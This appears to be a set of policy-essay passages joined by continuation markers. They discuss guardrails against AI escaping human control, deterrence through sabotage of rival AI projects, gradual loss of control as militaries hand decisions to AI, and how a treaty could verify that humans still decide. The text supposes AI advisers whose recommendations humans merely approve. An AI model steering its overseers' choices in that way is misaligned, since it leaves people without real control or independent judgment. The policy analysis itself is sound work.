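Stepping in is a form of refusal, and openness about risks would help people understand what they were dealing with. The burden seems modest, mainly inspections, disclosure and perhaps some delayed releases. But a prime minister who signed everything her aligned AI adviser sent her could comply with all four guardrails. The guardrails are meant to stop AI from escaping human control, which is a sensible priority when nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. However, they do not require the humans in control to decide anything themselves, or to have wishes that did not come from the AI.

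Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a voluntary moratorium on dangerous AI would fail because armed forces want the dangerous abilities and because, without verification, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and carry on. They expect deterrence to work better, with states threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. The sabotage could range from tampering with a model's training to, in the extreme, missile strikes on data centres. Deterrence might prevent one country from dominating the rest, at the risk of starting a war. It would do nothing about the gradual loss of control that they also describe, because armies and companies that hand decisions to AI one at a time give their rivals nothing to attack.

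One commenter on Greenblatt's post thought the main obstacle to a ban was getting the powerful to agree to it, since states can enforce rules once they have agreed. The commenter hoped AI could help people coordinate. Superintelligent advisers might find terms that human diplomats would miss, or design inspections that both sides could trust, though each adviser would still bargain for its own side.

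A promise to keep humans in charge would be unusually difficult to verify. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but they can't easily tell whether a general made a decision or only approved an AI's. A country could formally comply by ordering its officers to approve whatever the AI recommends. A treaty could instead require something inspectors can observe, such as a 24-hour wait between an AI's recommendation to move troops and the order to move them. Each country would follow that rule only if it was confident it could survive whatever the other did in those 24 hours.
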